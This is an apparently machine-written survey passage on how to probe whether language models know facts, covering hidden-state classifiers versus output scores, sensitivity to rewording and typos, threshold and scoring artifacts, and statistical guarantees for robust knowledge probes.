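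Philosophers have long disagreed about whether a correct answer is enough to show knowledge. *Defining Knowledge* (Fierro et al., 2024) adapts five philosophical definitions of knowledge to language models and surveys philosophers and computer scientists about them. The first equates knowledge with true belief, and the second also requires justification. The third, a virtue-based definition, requires the true belief to come from intellectual ability rather than luck. The fourth treats knowledge as a basic state with no simpler components, and the fifth links it to successful prediction.

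The measures above are closest to true belief, using a high probability or rank as a proxy for belief. None of them measures justification. A virtue-based definition gives the clearest reason to care about wording, because an answer that disappears when the question is reworded without changing its meaning seems less likely to come from ability. But the definition doesn't specify how many wordings a model must handle.

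### Knowledge that does not reach the output

Because $K$ depends on a scoring function, researchers can use it to compare what a model expresses with what its internal numbers contain. Gekhman and colleagues call a score external if it uses only the probabilities of the model's output, and internal if it can also use hidden states. A model has hidden knowledge of a set of facts if an internal score gives a statistically significantly higher average $K$ than any external score.

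*Inside-Out* tested this on Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B, using about 1,700 questions per model about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. For each question, the researchers collected the greedy answer and 1,000 sampled answers, and another language model marked them as right or wrong. For 64% of questions, the correct answer from the database did not appear among the samples, so the researchers added it to the candidates.

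They compared three external scores: the probability of the answer's tokens, the same probability adjusted for length, and the probability that the model labels the answer correct when prompted to judge it. The internal score came from a linear classifier on the model's hidden states. They trained it on 2,000 other questions that the model had answered correctly, using the right answer and one wrong answer to each. This was meant to teach the classifier to distinguish between answers to the same question, rather than to detect which questions are hard for the model.

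The classifier had a higher average $K$ than every external score for all three models and all four types of question. The average relative gap was 40%. With a gap of this size, the classifier would rank 70% of the pairs correctly if the best external score ranked 50% correctly. The gap was 57% for Gemma but only 14% for Llama, whose own judgements of its answers were nearly as good as the classifier's.

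In 9% of questions, the classifier ranked the right answer above every wrong candidate even though the model had not generated it in 1,000 attempts. The figure fell to 7.2% when the answer also had to have a token probability below 0.01. Luck is unlikely to explain this. The models gave more than 200 different answers to a typical spouse question, judging by the number the researchers had to mark, so a random ranking would seldom put the right one first. But these right answers were added from a database, while the wrong ones came from the model, so a difference in form might have helped the classifier.

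Choosing the sampled answer with the highest classifier score raised average accuracy from 21.2%, for greedy answers, to 23.7%. When the researchers added correct answers that sampling had missed to the candidates, accuracy reached 32.0%. A system that had to find its candidates by sampling therefore missed most of the potential gain.

The experiment also used only one wording per question. The definition averages over paraphrases, but the researchers left them out because sampling, marking and scoring so many answers already took substantial resources. The study is evidence that a classifier can rank answers better than the output probabilities do, but it did not test whether that ranking holds when the question is reworded. "Never generated" also means never generated in response to one prompt. Calderon and colleagues suggest that a model may be able to recall apparently hidden facts in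 a different context, so a second wording might have produced some of the missing answers.

Other studies disagree about how much of the signal is internal. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) found that most of it was already in the output scores. *Masked by Consensus* (2026) trained classifiers to predict whether a model's answers were right, using either that model's hidden states or another model's. The model's own states gave no advantage on a random sample of questions. They gave an advantage of about 5% on factual questions where the models disagreed, but none on mathematical reasoning. A classifier can therefore predict errors partly from information that any similar model has, such as signs that a question is difficult. Ranking answers to the same question removes the effect of difficulty, but another model's hidden states might still rank them well.

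### Disagreement without a faulty probe

One question from *Inside-Out* shows how much scores can differ. Gemma had to name the company that makes the Volvo B58. The B58 is a bus, but BMW makes an engine with the same name. The researchers counted both "Volvo Buses" and "Volvo" as correct.

| Answer | Correct | Token probability | Model's judgement that it is correct | Hidden-state classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
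| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| **$K$** | | **0.375** | **0.625** | **1** |

Pairing each of the two right answers with each of the four wrong ones gives eight pairs. Token probability ranks the right answer higher in three pairs and the model's own judgement does so in five. The classifier does so in all eight, so Gemma's knowledge of who makes the B58 is perfect by the classifier's score.

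Suppose Gemma answers "BMW", as it usually would, and each score serves as a probe with a threshold of 0.5. The answer passes on token probability (0.761) and fails on the classifier's score (0.024). Rejecting it is correct if the purpose is to stop a wrong answer. The classifier's scores are also the evidence that Gemma knows the right answer. Both conclusions can hold because a model can distinguish right answers from wrong ones and still give a wrong one. Token probability accurately reflects that Gemma is likely to write "BMW", but it is a poor guide to whether that answer is true.

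Even a hidden-state classifier may not measure truth. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) altered models' hidden states to find out how they produce right and wrong answers. When a strong association led a model to a wrong answer, the model went through nearly the same internal steps as when it recalled a correct one. The researchers concluded that hidden states mainly reflect whether a model is drawing on stored knowledge, not whether its answer is correct. "BMW" looks like an error of this kind, although the classifier ranked it low.

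Probes can also give different results because they use different standards for wording. If a model answers the Treaty of Tordesillas question correctly under some wordings but not others, a probe that requires at least one success should count the answer as known, and a probe that requires success under every wording should not. Low agreement between two methods is therefore not enough to show that either one is broken.

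This defence works only if the probes have different purposes. Zhao and colleagues judged all six of their probes by whether the answer was right, so if two probes disagree about the same answer, one of them must be wrong.

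## Whether the probe or the model's knowledge is unstable

When a typo changes a probe's output, the cause may be the probe or a change in what the model can recall. Zhao and colleagues treat such changes as a weakness of the probes, which assumes that the model's knowledge stays fixed. Other researchers argue that the knowledge itself depends on how a question is written.

A simple equation helps to separate the possibilities. Let $s_{iw}$ be a probe's score for question $i$ after a change $w$, such as adding a typo to every question:

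$$s_{iw} = k_i + b_w + e_{iw}$$

Here $k_i$ is how well the model knows the answer, $b_w$ is a shift that affects every question equally, and $e_{iw}$ is a change that affects only this question. If only $b_w$ changes, the order of the questions stays the same, so AUROC is unaffected and a new threshold restores the old verdicts. If $e_{iw}$ is large, the order changes and no threshold can fully restore them.

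A common shift also moves all the changed verdicts in the same direction. When Zhao and colleagues shuffled the options for Mistral, the none-of-the-above probe's verdicts changed in both directions about equally often, so a common shift cannot be the whole explanation. But a large $e_{iw}$ does not show whether the probe or the model's knowledge is unstable, because either could produce it.

### The case for brittle knowledge

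Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) argue in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* that the model's knowledge is unstable, rather than the classifier used to probe it. Earlier studies had trained classifiers on hidden states from one kind of text and found that they often failed on another, but this may show only that the classifiers had never seen the second kind. Haller and colleagues therefore altered the statements first, then trained and tested new classifiers on the altered text. If these still could not distinguish true statements from false ones, they took this as evidence that the model's hidden states no longer separated the two well.

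They tested ten models with 1 to 70 billion parameters on four datasets. The simplest, True-False, consists of plain statements about topics such as cities and animals. The other three (MMLU, OpenBookQA and TruthfulQA) supplied questions, each paired with a right or wrong answer. They altered the text by adding one to five character errors or stray punctuation marks, negating it, translating it into French or Spanish, or rewriting it in the word order of Yoda from *Star Wars*. Negation makes a true statement false, so it is not strictly a perturbation.

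To place all these alterations on one scale, the researchers measured how unusual the text was for each model. Their measure was perplexity, which for a text of $N$ tokens $u_1, \dots, u_N$ is

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log P(u_i \mid u_1, \dots, u_{i-1})\right)$$

A model that gives every token a probability of 0.1 has a perplexity of 10. If the probabilities fall to 0.02, the perplexity rises to 50. For OLMo, whose training data is public, statements with higher perplexity tended to contain word sequences rarer in that data.

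The researchers compared a linear classifier, a small neural network and P(True), which resembles self-reflection but uses the probability the model assigns to "correct" instead of only its choice. For Llama 3.1 8B on the original True-False statements, all three had an AUROC of at least 0.96. All three declined as the text became less typical. On MMLU, the decline was about as steep for questions the model had answered correctly in their original form as for the full set, so it was not confined to facts the model got wrong.

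A misplaced threshold cannot explain these results, because AUROC does not use one. The classifiers are also less likely to be the cause, because P(True) declined too and involves no training on hidden states.

### Could the classifiers be at fault?

Some of the details still point to the measuring methods as a source of the instability. The table shows how steeply AUROC on True-False fell as perplexity rose. A more negative slope means less robustness.

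| Model | Neural network | Linear classifier | P(True) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.45 | −0.49 | −0.71 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.43 | −0.46 | −0.64 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | −1.53 | −0.98 | −0.37 |
| Gemma 3 4B | −0.07 | 0.00 | −0.08 |
| Gemma 3 12B | −0.17 | −0.11 | −0.19 |

Of the three Llama models, the largest is the least robust according to both classifiers and the most robust according to P(True), so the three methods cannot all be measuring the same underlying knowledge.

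Comparisons between models are also difficult because each model has its own perplexity scale. Larger models usually predict unusual text better, so the same fall in AUROC may occur over a smaller range of perplexity, which would make the slope steeper. Haller and colleagues call the slopes standardized, but a fully standardized slope with a single predictor cannot be below −1, so the units are unclear.

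Gemma's flat slopes on the other three datasets are also ambiguous. The linear classifier's slopes were all 0.00, with standard errors of 0.00. A robust model could produce this result, but so could a classifier that performed no better than chance throughout. The researchers excluded Llama 3.2 1B from their comparison of model sizes for a similar reason: its AUROC was only 0.59 on the original statements, which left it little room to fall.

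The classifiers may also have used hidden states from the wrong layer or token. For each dataset, the researchers chose the layer that worked best on the original statements and used it for the altered ones as well. They always took the hidden state at the final token. Changing the word order changes which word comes last, and a model may need more layers to process a misspelled name. Choosing the layer and token again for each alteration would show how much of the decline came from these choices.

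Negation hardly affected the hidden-state classifiers on True-False but lowered the AUROC of P(True), which suggests that the hidden states still contained the distinction between true and false statements and the output-based probe failed to detect it. Translation lowered AUROC sharply without raising perplexity, so the text being unusual for the model does not fully explain the drop. Some of the machine translations may have been faulty, however.

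Even a real loss of separation does not necessarily mean that the model lacks the knowledge. Several typos in "The city of Surat is located in India" could prevent a model from recognizing Surat, even if it can locate the city when the name is spelled correctly. The model would still know the fact by Yin and colleagues' lenient standard. Testing whether the model can answer the altered questions would help, but Haller and colleagues measured its accuracy only on the originals. Their results are good evidence that the signals of truth available to these probes depend on surface form, but weaker evidence that the stored knowledge does.

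### When the threshold is in the wrong place

In an experiment from *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, a model's answers were useless even though its output scores contained most of the information needed to answer correctly. Qwen3-0.6B read a list of premises and a possible conclusion, and had to reply YES if the conclusion followed and NO otherwise. Half of the 1,200 conclusions were valid. Each of the others differed from a valid one by a single change in meaning, usually a reversal such as adding "not". The model replied YES every time, so its accuracy was 50%.

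Before choosing a token, a model computes a raw score, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary. The researchers subtracted the logit for NO from the logit for YES:

$$m = z_{\text{YES}} - z_{\text{NO}}$$

When limited to these two tokens, the model replies YES if this margin is above zero. The margin was always above zero, so the model would always reply YES, but the margin was usually higher for valid conclusions, with an AUROC of 0.89. A linear classifier on the hidden states reached 0.96 on arguments whose logical structures were not in its training data.

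Suppose, for example, that two valid conclusions have margins of 3.5 and 3.1, and two invalid ones have margins of 2.7 and 2.2. With a threshold of 0, the model replies YES to all four. Raising the threshold to 2.9 makes all four replies correct without changing the margins.

The actual margins were centred 4.6 standard deviations above zero. The researchers fitted a new threshold on 29 of the 30 logical structures, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this until each structure had been tested. This raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. Placing the threshold at the median margin gave the same accuracy without labels, but relied on knowing that half the conclusions were valid.

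Adding four solved examples to the prompt had almost the same effect. The centre of the margins moved to within 0.01 standard deviations of zero, and accuracy rose to 82%. The order of the margins changed much less: the rank correlation between the margins before and after was 0.79. This may help explain why a solved example had such a large effect on most of the probes Zhao and colleagues tested. An example can push the replies to every question in the same direction without much changing which questions are easier for the model.

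### Ninety versions of the prompt

The researchers then tested whether threshold shifts could explain sensitivity to prompts more generally. They varied the phrasing of the request, the words used as answer labels and the order of the options for five models with up to 8 billion parameters. Across 90 combinations with meaningful labels, accuracy fell as the centre of the margins moved away from the threshold in either direction (rank correlation −0.93). Accuracy was at chance once the distance exceeded about two standard deviations.

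This relationship is partly arithmetic, since a model with all its margins on one side of the threshold must score 50% on a balanced test. But the ranking by margin changed much less across prompts than accuracy did. For each model, the AUROC of the margin varied two to eight times less than accuracy. For Qwen3-4B, correcting the threshold reduced the standard deviation of accuracy from 10.7 percentage points to 2.2.

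However, the correction has to be fitted to the prompt. When the researchers applied a threshold from one phrasing to another, accuracy was 77% to 83% if the two phrasings had similar offsets, but 63% to 75% if their offsets differed by two standard deviations. A probe that keeps the threshold from its original development set can therefore remain unstable even when the model ranks the questions well.

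In 30 other combinations, the labels were arbitrary symbols, such as "B" for a valid conclusion and "A" for an invalid one. The larger models' margins sometimes ranked invalid conclusions above valid ones, with an AUROC as low as 0.03 for Qwen3-4B. The model apparently distinguished valid conclusions from invalid ones but attached the wrong symbol to each. Reversing the scores would correct this ranking, but changing the threshold would not.

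### Three reasons for an uninformative answer

*When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* uses the margin and a hidden-state classifier together to diagnose why a model's answers are no better than chance:

| Diagnosis | AUROC of margin | AUROC of classifier | What would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misplaced threshold | High | High | A new threshold |
| Concealed verdict | About 0.5 | High | Access to the hidden states |
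| Absent verdict | Low | Low | Neither |

In the logic task, the problem was mainly a misplaced threshold, though a small part of the verdict was concealed. To test whether the method could also detect an absent verdict, the researchers gave Qwen3-0.6B a series of moves on a grid and asked whether a stated final position was correct. For routes of four to six moves, the AUROC was 0.54 for the margin and 0.58 for the classifier, so there was little for either to detect. For routes of two or three moves, the figures were 0.59 and 0.70, which suggests that the classifier picked up some information missing from the output. A verdict that appears absent may still be present, since a linear classifier can miss information stored in a more complicated form.

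The researchers challenge claims of hidden knowledge mainly with results from the logic task, where the classifier's advantage over the margin was 0.076 for the smallest model and only 0.008 for the 8-billion-parameter one. Their challenge is a strong objection to studies that compare a classifier only with the model's final answers, because in such studies the effect of a bad threshold can look like hidden knowledge.

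The objection is weaker against Gekhman and colleagues' *Inside-Out*, which already compared its classifier with output scores. That comparison used only rankings, so moving a threshold could not close the gap between the two. The tasks also differ. *Inside-Out* tested facts the model had to recall, while the logic task supplied the premises and tested whether a conclusion followed.

Even on the logic task, much of the classifier's success may come from recognizing plausible sentences instead of checking the logic. When the researchers removed the premises, its AUROC fell only from 0.96 to 0.82. It fell much further, from 0.92 to 0.59, when the false conclusion used the same words as the true one with their roles exchanged.

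In a separate experiment, models had to write a conclusion themselves. A baseline using ten visible features of the answer, such as its length and whether it was complete, predicted correctness at least as well as the hidden-state classifiers did, probably because these small models often failed by writing fragments. The result may not extend to short factual answers, since a wrong date can look just like a right one, but it shows why hidden-state classifiers need to be compared with simpler baselines.

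### When the scoring is at fault

Some apparent instability comes from how replies are scored. On the same logic task, Qwen3-8B scored 84.8% when it wrote its reply freely, compared with 93.2% for the 4-billion-parameter model. But 113 of Qwen3-8B's 1,200 replies contained neither YES nor NO, and the researchers counted these as wrong. Its accuracy on the rest was 93.7%.

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of the reported sensitivity to prompts comes from scoring of this kind. They tested seven models on six benchmarks, with 12 prompt templates for each benchmark. The templates varied the instructions and the answer format, for example by numbering the options instead of lettering them, but not the content of the task. For multiple-choice questions, the conventional scoring method compared the probabilities of the answer options. In the alternative method,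 the tested model wrote a reply and another language model judged whether it matched the correct answer.

On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, Gemma 2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across templates under conventional scoring, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. When the language model judged the answers instead, the standard deviation was 0.5 points. The judge made little difference on the mathematics benchmark, where the conventional method could already recognize different ways of writing the same expression. This suggests that rigid scoring, and not just a more lenient judge, caused the difference elsewhere.

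But accuracy can stay steady even when a model gets different questions right. In a human check of 50 questions from each benchmark, all 12 templates gave the same result, right or wrong, on 73% of questions. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, they did so on only 52%. The models always chose the most likely token, so random sampling does not explain the changes. This test of consistency is strict, since a single differing template is enough to fail a question, but the changes still matter for a probe that must judge individual questions.

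The templates also left the wording of the questions unchanged. In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of rewording by generating five paraphrases of each of about 53,000 multiple-choice questions. The rankings of the 34 models stayed fairly stable, but accuracy fell significantly. They scored the models by their most probable token, the kind of method that Hua and colleagues criticize. However, they kept the answer format and order of options the same in the paraphrases, so a mismatch in format is a less obvious explanation for the fall.

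Their baseline results include a more extreme example, in which the scores measure almost nothing about what the models know. Four models, from Falcon, EuroLLM and the BLOOM family, had identical accuracies on all six benchmarks, between 22% and 27%. The simplest explanation is that all four picked the same option every time, much as Qwen3-0.6B always replied YES.

Scoring errors can also affect a knowledge probe through its correctness labels. If a new prompt template causes the scoring method to mark more right answers as wrong, the probe's later outputs can change even if the model's knowledge stays the same.

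### Unfamiliar statements in the prompt

Another way to test stability is to change the context of a question. Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025), in *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, had 21 open models judge whether statements about cities, medicines and word meanings were true, false or neither. They then placed 100 other statements before each question. Some came from familiar fiction, such as one about Bikini Bottom, the home of SpongeBob SquarePants. Others used invented names, such as the city of Norminsk. The retraction rate is the share of true statements that the model first accepted as true but then no longer did:

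$$\text{retraction rate} = \frac{\#\{\text{true statements accepted before but not after}\}}{\#\{\text{true statements accepted before}\}}$$

For cities, the median retraction rate was 51% or 53% with invented names, depending on how the researchers generated them. It was 27% with fictional places, and 17% with only statements that are true within the fiction. The pattern was similar for word meanings. These changes are much larger than those from extra spaces or typos, but they come from a different kind of perturbation, because the added statements may suggest a new standard for what counts as true.

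Hidden-state classifiers appeared far more stable, with median retraction rates below 8%. The researchers kept the hidden states the same and retrained the classifier with the invented or fictional statements labelled as true, so the models did not read the 100 additional statements. The low rates show that the boundary between true and other statements hardly moved when the labels changed. Because the experiment did not test whether the hidden states would change with the prompt, it does not establish that the models' knowledge is steady and only their outputs are unstable.

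A common shift could also explain many of the retractions in the prompting experiment. A prompt containing 100 statements about places that do not exist might make a model more likely to answer "neither" to everything, and the statements closest to the cut-off would change first. In an exploratory analysis, Dies and colleagues found that retracted statements often involved rare concepts, technical terms or ambiguous names, which are plausible borderline cases. Comparing how the statements rank before and after the prompt would help distinguish a general shift away from answering "true" from a loss of particular facts.

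The study also does not show that familiar facts are more stable in general, because it mainly varied the familiarity of the surrounding statements, not of the facts under test. Haller and colleagues compared subjects within MMLU and found that those with more typical text were not necessarily more robust. World history was less robust than sociology, with a slope of −2.04 compared with −0.57, even though its text had lower perplexity. The history questions were about ten times as long, so length may explain some of the difference.

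### How consistent the leading models are now

Most of these experiments used models with fewer than 100 billion parameters. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) provides more recent evidence from 18 models, including the leading ones. The benchmark has 544 text and image prompts that people find easy, arranged in families of four related tasks. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly on a single try. When they had to succeed consistently across repeated tries and related prompts, the average fell to 85.8%.

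The same five models succeeded at least once in every family. Across all 18 models, the gap between succeeding at least once and succeeding consistently ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points. The leading models have improved significantly on the benchmark over six months, according to Google's *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon*.

Occasional errors could produce most of the drop from single to repeated success, even if no particular wording causes trouble. A model that succeeds on 96% of independent attempts would succeed four times in a row 85% of the time, and one that succeeds on 98% would do so 92% of the time. The benchmark is also only a rough measure of how stable factual knowledge is, because it covers a wide range of elementary tasks and 73% of the remaining errors involved visual perception.

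## What a robust probe would have to guarantee

A probe that accepts every question never changes its verdict, so stability alone is easy to achieve. A useful probe must also separate what the model knows from what it does not, and its information must come from the model. Three published lists of criteria each cover part of this. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four conditions that a model's internal state should meet to count as belief-like. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, 2026) combines earlier proposals into five tests for classifiers that use hidden states to tell true statements from false ones. Yin and colleagues set four requirements for algorithms that search for a wording to which the model gives the right answer. None is a specification for knowledge probes in general, but together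 they support six requirements.

### The six requirements

A robust probe gives the same verdict on a question for every wording in a declared set. Researchers have to declare the set because a question can be worded in any number of ways, and a probe that handles typos may still fail on paraphrases. Herrmann and Levinstein include consistency across wordings in their coherence condition. "The cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup" should yield the same belief; if they don't, the method is measuring features of the sentence. To test a probe, researchers would run it on every wording in the set, count the questions whose verdict never changes, and compare that count with chance.

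Requiring the same verdict for every wording assumes that the verdict is about the fact. Some systems instead use a probe to decide whether to show the user a particular answer, and that probe's verdict should change if a new wording turns the model's answer from right to wrong. A test therefore has to record the answers too, because a changed verdict is a failure if the answer stayed the same but may be correct if the answer also changed.

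The verdict must also respond to changes in meaning. A probe that responded only to the topic would give the same score to "Riga is in Latvia" and "Riga is not in Latvia", yet do very well on tests of stability under paraphrase. When Levinstein and Herrmann added negated sentences to a set of common facts, the accuracy of classifiers trained to recognize true statements fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, even when the training included some other negated sentences. To test a probe on questions, researchers could replace a famous treaty in a question with an obscure one. The model may know both answers, in which case the verdict need not change, so the test should use pairs in which the model answers one question correctly and the other incorrectly.

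The probe has to separate right answers from wrong ones better than chance under each wording. A probe that does this may still be detecting something other than truth. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that researchers can test only on settled, unambiguous facts, and that on such facts truth coincides with other properties, such as being easy to verify online. The labels also record facts that people know but the model may not. "The city of Bissau is in Congo" is false, but as Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad note, a model that never encountered Bissau in training may have no information about it either way.

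A probe should reject questions about things that do not exist, since no model can have learned the answers. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad call this selectivity and test it with computer-generated names such as Staakess, supposedly a city. This test is only a minimum requirement, because a probe could pass by learning to recognize strange names and still accept questions about real but obscure places.

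The knowledge a probe detects has to come from the model, not from a hint or passage in the prompt or from the labels used to train a classifier. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad kept each statement and its negation in the same part of the data, so that their classifiers were never tested on the negation of a statement from training. Researchers can also train the same classifier on randomly assigned labels, as Hewitt and Liang proposed in 2019, to see how much it can memorize. They can also repeat the test with a different model's hidden states. In *Masked by Consensus*, these predicted the original model's errors as well as its own hidden states did on a random sample of questions.

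A threshold that works on one set of questions should also work on others, because people mostly need probes for questions they can't already answer. This is part of what Herrmann and Levinstein call uniformity. If a high score meant "true" for statements about numbers and "false" for statements about cities, nobody could interpret the scores on a new subject. Researchers can test this by fixing the threshold, applying it to new subjects and new prompt templates, and counting the correct verdicts.

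### How the published lists differ

The closest published criteria to the six requirements are as follows:

| Requirement | Herrmann and Levinstein | Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad | Yin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same verdict after rewording | Coherence | Generalization, in part | None |
| Verdict responds to meaning | Coherence | None | None |
| Better-than-chance discrimination | Accuracy | Correlation | Optimality, in part |
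| Rejection of invented facts | None | Selectivity | Robustness |
| No knowledge from outside the model | Use, in part | Manipulation, in part | Truthfulness and robustness |
| Threshold carries over | Uniformity | Generalization | None |

In Yin and colleagues' list, "robustness" means that a search should tend to find no successful wording for a fact the model cannot answer, not that results are stable under rewording. Truthfulness means that a new wording must keep the subject and relation of the original question, and universality means that the method should work on most language models. Optimality requires the search to find as much prompt-sensitive knowledge as possible, so one successful wording is enough. The verdict can still be stable if the search reaches the same result from any starting wording.

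Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad match two of their criteria to Herrmann and Levinstein's accuracy and uniformity, but list no counterpart to coherence. Their definition of generalization mentions new phrasing as well as new subjects, but they tested it mainly by training classifiers on one subject and applying them to others. Only Herrmann and Levinstein make stability under rewording an explicit condition, and they treat it as a matter of degree.

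The two lists also conflict over negation. Herrmann and Levinstein's coherence requirement includes the rules of probability, so a model that gives a statement a probability of 0.9 should give its negation 0.1. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad reject this as a general assumption, because a model may have little support for either. If the statement is about an invented city, the model would still have to divide probability between the statement and its negation, perhaps 0.5 each, which looks the same as well-informed uncertainty about a coin toss. Knowledge probes need to separate these cases, which is a good reason not to treat every low score for a statement as support for its negation.

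Both lists also require evidence that the model uses the information the classifier detects. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad shifted hidden states in the direction that each classifier associated with truth, and compared the change in the probability of the correct continuation with the change for a random continuation of the same length. At the strongest setting, the difference was 0.44 standard deviations for their own classifier, 0.41 for an earlier one called TTPD and 0.16 for the simplest. But TTPD transferred poorly to new subjects, so a direction can affect the output without being a reliable guide to truth.

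A probe used only to decide when to abstain could do without this causal evidence, since it only needs to predict errors. The evidence matters more for concluding that the model itself knows the answer, because a classifier may rely on signs that a question is difficult that do not affect how the model answers. The test requires access to hidden states, so it does not apply to probes that only prompt the model.

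### Why a guarantee needs a third verdict

Suppose that a probe accepts a question when its score $s(q)$ is at least $t$, and that rewording can move the score by up to $d$ in either direction:

$$|s(q) - s(q')| \leq d \quad \text{for any two wordings } q \text{ and } q' \text{ of the same question}$$

If $s(q) \geq t + d$, every rewording scores at least $s(q) - d \geq t$, so the probe accepts them all. If $s(q) < t - d$, every rewording scores at most $s(q) + d < t$, so the probe rejects them all. Between these two limits, the probe may accept one wording and reject another. For example, it accepts a question that scores $t + d/2$ but rejects a rewording that lowers the score by $d$, to $t - d/2$.

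In the invented development set of eight questions introduced at the start, the verdicts on the questions scoring 0.66 and 0.58 are uncertain when the threshold is 0.6 and $d = 0.1$. If $d$ is 0.15, the verdicts on the questions scoring 0.74 and 0.45 are uncertain too, bringing the total to four of the eight.

A probe can avoid contradicting itself by returning a third verdict, "undetermined", for scores in a band around the threshold $t$. The band only has to extend $d/2$ to each side, not a full $d$. If the probe accepts at $t + d/2$ or above and rejects below $t - d/2$, a score would have to move by more than $d$ to get from acceptance to rejection or back. Rewording can still change acceptance to undetermined, but never to rejection. In the example with $d = 0.1$, only the question at 0.58 is undetermined. The probe accepts the question at 0.66, and rewording can lower its score only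 to 0.56, which is inside the band.

Research on image classifiers and similar systems uses the same idea. *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (2021) adds an extra class for inputs on which the classifier cannot guarantee a stable result. *Beyond Robustness* (2021) calls a classifier globally robust if it gives any two sufficiently similar inputs the same label or assigns at least one of them to the extra class.

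Without the extra class, such a guarantee is impossible for inputs that can vary continuously. *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness* (2023) proves that no non-trivial classifier of real-valued features is globally robust, however small the permitted change. Any path from an accepted input to a rejected one must cross a boundary, and inputs on opposite sides of that boundary can be arbitrarily close.

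This theorem does not apply directly to questions. Text changes in discrete steps, and a series of rewordings that exactly preserve the meaning never leads to a different question. A probe with two verdicts could therefore be perfectly stable if it depended only on meaning. A probe needs a third verdict if its score changes with the wording, as the scores of existing probes do.

A probe that gives the third verdict, undetermined, to every question never contradicts itself, so researchers have to report how often it gives a definite verdict. *Robust Adversarial Classification via Abstaining* (2021) proves that a classifier with an option to abstain can become more robust only by performing worse on ordinary inputs. Widening the undetermined band prevents some reversals, but it also withholds verdicts that would have been correct.

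In practice, the main obstacle is that nobody knows $d$. The largest change in a sample of rewordings is only a lower bound on it. *Playing it Safe* (2019) addresses a similar problem in neural networks, where computing an input's exact distance from the boundary is generally infeasible. It uses an adversarial attack, a deliberate search for a small change that alters the classification, to decide whether to abstain. A knowledge probe could likewise search for a rewording that reverses its verdict and return "undetermined" if it finds one, though failing to find one would not prove that none exists.

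"Undetermined" also differs from the label "neither" in Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad's classifier, which sorts statements into true, false and neither. "Neither" means that the model lacks enough support for the statement or its negation, which makes the label closer to a rejection. The classifier can also abstain, through conformal prediction. This method uses a separate set of labelled statements to select the plausible labels for a new statement, so that the correct label is among them at least 90% of the time. The classifier abstains if the method selects no label or more than one.

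Conformal prediction's 90% guarantee is an average over statements similar to those in the labelled set. It may not hold for an unfamiliar style of wording, and it does not ensure that two wordings of one statement receive the same label.

### What a random sample of rewordings can guarantee

Researchers can bound how often a verdict changes without knowing $d$. Let $p$ be the share of rewordings that change the verdict on a question, under some declared way of drawing rewordings at random. The chance of seeing no change in $n$ independent draws is $(1-p)^n$. For a change rate of 5% and 59 draws, this is

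$$0.95^{59} \approx 0.0485$$

If 5% or more of all rewordings changed the probe's verdict, a test of 59 randomly drawn rewordings would find no change less than 5% of the time. A researcher who sees no change in such a test can therefore put the rate below 5% with 95% confidence. If exactly one rewording changes the verdict, the same conclusion requires 93 rewordings in total. Putting the rate below 1% with the same confidence requires 299 rewordings with no change.

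The bound applies only to rewordings drawn in the same way as those tested. If the sampler adds typos, the result does not cover paraphrases. The draws must also be independent, which is doubtful if a language model writes all 59 paraphrases in one reply, making each differ from the last.

Testing each of 1,000 questions this way would take 59,000 rewordings. Some unstable questions would also pass by luck. If every question had a change rate of exactly 5%, about 48 would show no change. A test that draws a random question and a random rewording each time needs just 59 draws for the whole set, but it bounds only the average change rate. The verdicts on 4% of the questions could change under every rewording without violating that bound.

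*Certifying Knowledge Comprehension in LLMs* (Chaudhary, Jain and Singh, 2024) applies this kind of statistics to models' answers. Its method, LLMCert-C (originally QuaCer-C), starts from a knowledge graph, a network of facts in which each link joins two entities. A program picks a random path through the graph and turns it into a question, such as which country contains the place where Paul Sophus Epstein died. It chooses among different names for the same things and adds passages that contain the information needed to answer. In a harder version, it also shuffles the passages and adds distracting ones.

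The researchers drew 250 prompts for each certificate and counted the correct answers, $k$. They then calculated a Clopper–Pearson interval, which contains the true success rate with at least 95% confidence. With $X$ as the number of correct answers in 250 draws, its lower and upper ends, $p_l$ and $p_u$, satisfy

$$P(X \geq k \mid p_l) = 0.025, \qquad P(X \leq k \mid p_u) = 0.025$$

The 59-draw rule is a one-sided version of the same calculation for the case where no changes are observed. The table gives results on general knowledge from Wikidata5m, a graph based on Wikidata and Wikipedia. The intervals are averages over 50 groups of questions, each with its own starting point in the graph.

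| Model | Accuracy on fixed questions | Interval without distractors | Interval with distractors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.87 | 0.80–0.89 | 0.64–0.75 |
| GPT-4o | 0.88 | 0.80–0.89 | 0.62–0.74 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.81 | 0.72–0.83 | 0.43–0.56 |
| Llama 11B | 0.61 | 0.50–0.63 | 0.33–0.45 |
| Llama 1B | 0.38 | 0.30–0.41 | 0.22–0.33 |

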